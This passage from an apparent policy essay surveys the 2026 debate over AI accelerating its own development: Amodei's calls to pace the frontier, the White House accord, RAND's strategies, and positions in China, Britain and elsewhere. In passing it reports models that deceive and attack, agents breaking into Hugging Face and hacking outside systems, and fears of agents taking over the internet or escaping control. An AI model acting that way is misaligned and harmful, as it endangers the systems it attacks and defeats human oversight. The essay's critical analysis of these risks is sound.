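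Evidence is harder to explain away if forecasters have said beforehand what they would conclude from it. A sceptic who has said that a test result would triple their estimate of the chance of a rapid acceleration, for example, can't easily call that result irrelevant later. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated how likely such an acceleration would be if AI achieved particular results in tests.

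Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts will be easier to check than most. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, an online store for computer games, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. If AI takes over all of AI research in 2027 and progress then barely speeds up, Erdil will have been wrong about the date but right to doubt the feedback loop. If people are still doing essential parts of the research at the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's dates will have been wrong, but nobody will have learned much about what happens once AI can do all of it.

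## Where company leaders, governments and other public figures stand

On 12 September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX soon welcomed the idea. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed an agreement at the White House that largely leaves them to police themselves. People who believe that AI has begun to speed up its own development disagree widely about what to do, and so do people who doubt it.

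### Executives who want to slow down

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, came to this position over several months. In January he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* creature who takes all day to say hello. By then he wanted governments to block or reverse the release of models that failed safety tests, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic wrote the same month that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, according to Scientific American.

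In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) no longer presented a slowdown as just an option: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. That timing depends on how fast agents' abilities grow.

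Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and attack, so he makes the option-value argument for waiting, believing that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

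His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

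Many people in the industry had already said something similar. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that in late July OpenAI's Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily. Around the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, petitioned the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Days before the essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the industry. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

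On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a general pacing of the frontier, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

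Olle Häggström, the mathematician who objected to Bostrom's life-expectancy argument, considered the offer extremely small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI would need six more generations of Claude to become critically capable. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the year or two that Amodei said he wanted. But both totals exaggerate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

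How long a slowdown needs to be depends on how hard alignment is. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so an American slowdown alone would not be enough. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a determined attempt to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China's government insisted on racing, Lifland would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they had to. Someone who agreed with Amodei that a year or two would be enough could see much less need for a treaty.

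Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told economists and central bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok on 17 October that "the singularity is here" (Clark, 2026, reprinted in *Import AI 477*). He meant that AI was beginning to speed up science so much that people would struggle to keep up. His evidence included AI's solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate. Clark described these as signs that AI can do frontier science, but they don't yet establish that science as a whole is moving faster. Vinge, whom Clark quoted, used "singularity" only for a world in which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress.

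Clark spent most of the lecture on how countries could share the benefits, so it is hard to count him among those whose main fear is an intelligence explosion. But he also co-wrote the September warning that governments might have little time to act once an explosion began.

### What the open statements commit people to

Journalists often cite two open statements as evidence that experts consider an intelligence explosion the main danger from AI. One of them is a single sentence signed in May 2023 by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't mention self-improvement. Someone could sign it while expecting superintelligence to arrive slowly, or while thinking that all three dangers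 deserve equal attention.

The October 2025 statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, made a much stronger demand. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and were joined by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The three chief executives who had signed in 2023 did not sign this statement.

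Calling for a ban on superintelligence differs slightly from treating an intelligence explosion as the central concern. The ban would apply even if superintelligence took fifty years of human research. It would also allow companies to automate AI research if they stopped short of superintelligence, though stopping might be hard if progress was accelerating. Most signatories are probably closer to those who reject premise 3 of the priority claim, because they fear superintelligence itself more than how quickly it arrives.

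The probabilities that famous people attach to "doom" are even harder to interpret or compare, because they are answers to different questions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reproduces part of a Wikipedia list that runs from 0 per cent for Yann LeCun to more than 95 per cent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. The list puts Hinton at 50 per cent, but he had been asked whether he was optimistic that humanity would find a good way forward, and answered that he was "kind of 50-50 on that". When he spoke about extinction within three decades, he gave 10 to 20 per cent. Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent covers anything that goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including wars and deliberate misuse.

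### The same forecast, opposite policies

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three "doctrines". The table gives their main features, along with the policy that each tends to encourage.

| Doctrine | Pace of AI progress | Whether people could control superintelligence | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | Fast | Yes, and whoever builds it first could overpower everyone else | Win the race |
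| Extinction | Fast | No, because alignment research is not on course to succeed in time | Stop or slow everyone |
| Replacement | Mostly slower | The question mostly doesn't arise | Compete as usual, and deal with job losses, manipulation and concentrated wealth |

People who hold the first two doctrines make nearly the same forecast, that AI will take over AI research and progress will accelerate dramatically. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded from this that a lead of a few months could be decisive. He wanted the United States and its allies to get far enough ahead that China would agree to give up the race in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. Yudkowsky concluded that everyone would die and that people should shut the whole effort down. They disagree about control, a question related to premise 3, and a measurement such as METR's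 has almost no bearing on it.

A simple example shows how much the case for racing depends on that question. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent, but also leads everyone to cut corners, so that the chance of the winner losing control rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The country's chance of being first and staying in control then rises only from 45 to 48 per cent, while the chance that nobody is in control quadruples. If racing did not increase the risk of losing control, the country's chance would rise to 72 per cent.

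The three categories fit arguments better than they fit people, and Amodei appears under all of them. He has written that democracies might turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting advantage, he assigns a substantial probability to catastrophe, and he has described a future in which AI cures diseases and does most jobs without overturning the political order. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, also supports two doctrines. They compare the only country with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but they expect people to lose control by default if anyone pursues AI self-improvement as fast as possible. Amadori and colleagues accept that many experts hedge in this way.

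The research organisation RAND has set out seven strategies for a US government that takes superintelligence seriously, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. At one end, the United States would seek a verifiable worldwide halt to AI development above some threshold. At the other, it would rely on markets and rapid trial and error to make AI safe. In between, it could dominate the field, develop superintelligence jointly with China, stop its own programme and threaten to destroy anyone else's, or rely on voluntary commitments and prepare to absorb accidents. The bleakest strategy is to build self-sustaining settlements that could survive if everything else failed.

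Which of these makes sense depends on five things that nobody knows:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and very capable AI can coexist at all
- whether rival countries can agree to hold back
- whether a leader could turn its lead into decisive power
- whether a government could suppress a rival's programme by force or by controlling technology

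Only the first is mainly about speed. RAND advises keeping every option open by paying now for safety research, ways to verify agreements and emergency plans. Clark thinks the United States has in practice chosen acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

### People who reject the premise or the priority

LeCun, Andrew Ng and Gary Marcus have all doubted that present methods will soon lead to human-level AI. In statements collected by Amadori and colleagues, LeCun said it was years and perhaps decades away, and Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, said "many decades". Marcus, a cognitive scientist, said talk of being on a path to it made him roll his eyes. These remarks date from 2025 or earlier, before the companies published their figures on automated research, so they are poor evidence of what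 the three would say about those figures.

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming disagree about how dangerous AI is. Marcus has warned that AI could produce persuasive lies on a scale that threatens democracy, and he signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. LeCun has called AI "intrinsically good" because it makes people smarter. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further and thinks AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created. A government would regulate heavily if it listened to Marcus and hardly at all if it listened to Andreessen, but in neither case would it organise its policy around an explosion.

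Others expect very capable AI soon but reject the view that an intelligence explosion should be the central concern. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence, calls the thesis that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). He also doubts that Amodei's slowdown is meant to succeed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the White House gathering in September, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." This is a sensible reason for a company to make its products safe, but it is less helpful if the danger comes from a model that the company uses internally before releasing it to customers.

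### The United States

President Trump wants the United States to dominate AI and prefers that companies regulate themselves. On 29 September he persuaded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed, but told reporters it was only "a start".

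The accord followed a summer of safety problems in the industry. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most were harmless in practice. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is direct evidence against relying only on companies to police themselves. However, the accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

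Trump's other decisions favour faster AI development. He backed more data centres on the same day that he unveiled a voluntary AI safety pact (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). His administration's proposed legislative framework would override state AI laws and create no new regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). Trump also ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The new name makes the subject of this debate harder to discuss, because an official who writes about superintelligence may now mean an ordinary chatbot.

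Trump's position on working with China is mixed. In early October, he rejected calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Yet his summit with Xi Jinping the month before had led to steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not let either check whether the other had slowed its AI development.

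### China, Britain and international bodies

American supporters of racing usually assume that China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, calls the idea of a US–China race for AI dominance largely a fiction. He argues that people in the West promote it, that many of them profit from it, and that the real race is between American companies. Chinese policy offers some support for his view. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading the use of AI throughout the economy, with a target of more than 70 per cent penetration for new AI devices and agents by 2027. This is closer to treating AI as a normal technology than to racing to build superintelligence.

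But Alibaba's chief executive has called human-level AI the company's main objective, and the Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of support for AI and robotics. A government can also change its mind quickly if it comes to believe that a rival is about to gain decisive power, so American talk of a race could help cause one.

China's diplomats have long supported human control of AI in principle. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called on countries to always keep AI under human control, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Countries would find it much harder to let foreign inspectors into their data centres than to agree on the principle of human control.

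Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has come closer than any other leader of a large Western country to adopting the concern about self-improvement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a speech his office published on 30 November 2026, he warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is a useful place to try because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and cannot enforce what its members agree.

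Burnham's reason for acting is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, but people who hold the governance view could support every item on his list. He has also indicated, according to *Business Quarter*, that international principles should come before a British law on AI, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a law in September. If the negotiations take years, Britain could have neither agreed principles nor a law during that time.

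International bodies have mostly declined to rank the risks. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs for a group of about thirty countries, notes that some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as human extinction, and that others do not. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, with a remit that covers development and human rights as well as safety. The European Union's AI Act restricts biased hiring software and also obliges developers of the most capable models to manage severe risks. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among those risks. The Act shows that politicians can address both kinds of harm in one law, though regulators may have to choose between them if they run short of staff.

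### What American voters heard about

Candidates in the US midterm elections of November 2026 talked about AI far more than in any earlier campaign, but seldom mentioned an intelligence explosion. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by lawyers at WilmerHale, found that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters can see these harms at home or at work. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

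The election results are weak evidence of how voters rank the dangers. Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and that groups favouring stronger safety rules did well. But a group may win a seat by advertising about something other than its main concern, and candidates choose issues that help them win, which may not be the ones they or their voters consider most serious.

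The two sets of concerns overlap most over data centres. A family worried about its electricity bill and a researcher worried about self-improving AI might both oppose a new one. If the company agreed to build its own power station, the family would no longer have a reason to object. The researcher still would, because the data centre would provide just as much computing power for AI research.

Some legislators work on both kinds of harm. In autumn 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced one bill to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control, and another to keep AI companions away from children. Hawley also joined the Democrat Mark Warner in proposing that companies report the jobs they cut because of AI.

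### Churches and trade unions

Religious leaders have mostly approached AI as a question of human dignity and work. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, who defended workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to dignity, justice and labour. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican note on AI published a few months earlier, had addressed extinction, but in connection with autonomous weapons. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. In May 2025, the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez urged Trump to develop AI tools that cure disease, but not autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody could control.

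Unions have concentrated on who decides how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, launched a "workers first" campaign in October 2025 that asks for bargaining rights, training and limits on surveillance. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in 2023 partly to stop studios from copying performers without consent. In 2024 it urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, but he vetoed it. The union supported the bill because actors had come to distrust AI companies, though they had no special stake in preventing disasters such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

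### What speakers gain

Critics of Anthropic say its warnings serve its own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which also means that the leading companies would keep their lead.

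Companies can gain by seeming powerful and by avoiding strict rules, but strict rules can also help a company if they cost its smaller rivals more. The charge that safety rules protect the leading companies is plausible for Amodei's proposals for audits and embedded evaluators, because their costs are largely fixed and so burden small developers most. The charge is weak for his proposed waiting period for each model that advances the frontier, since only the leader would have to wait while everyone else catches up.

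The stock market's reaction does not settle the matter either. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after it announced the 14-day wait. Investors may have thought the limit too small to matter, welcomed the prospect of a law that would bind Anthropic's competitors, or reacted to something else. Basu describes Anthropic's prospectus as warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks and can be sued for omitting them, so the warning may be a legal precaution even though it looks like boasting.

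Sceptics, campaigners and politicians have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if AI development doesn't slow down. LeCun left Meta to start a company pursuing an alternative to language models, and he will find investors more easily if they think language models are a dead end. Goertzel builds the kind of AI that a strict law might stop. Academics who criticise technology companies gain readers by doing so. Campaigners raise money from people who share their fears. Amadori and colleagues work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and for Conjecture, a company whose leaders share that aim. Politicians want to look strong, and Trump treats American dominance in AI as part of his legacy.

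A speaker's interest in giving a warning can make it worthless as evidence, but almost never makes it evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion is near, and then hears a company warn of one. If the company would be twice as likely to give the warning when it was true as when it was false, the person's estimate should rise to 33 per cent. If the company would give the same warning either way, because it helps sell shares, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. The estimate should fall only if the company is more likely to warn when no explosion is near than when one is.

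A statement deserves more trust when the speaker gave something up to make it. Hinton resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, and Coxon gave up a career at the leading companies. Their sacrifices are good evidence that they are sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right, because sincere people often make bad forecasts. Coxon also claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Even if that is accurate, it is still a report of their opinions.

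Relying on evidence that doesn't require trusting the speaker avoids this problem. That is why METR's access to Anthropic's data was valuable, and why Anthropic's redactions reduced its value. Embedded evaluators would help more if a company could not choose, pay or dismiss them, or decide what they publish.
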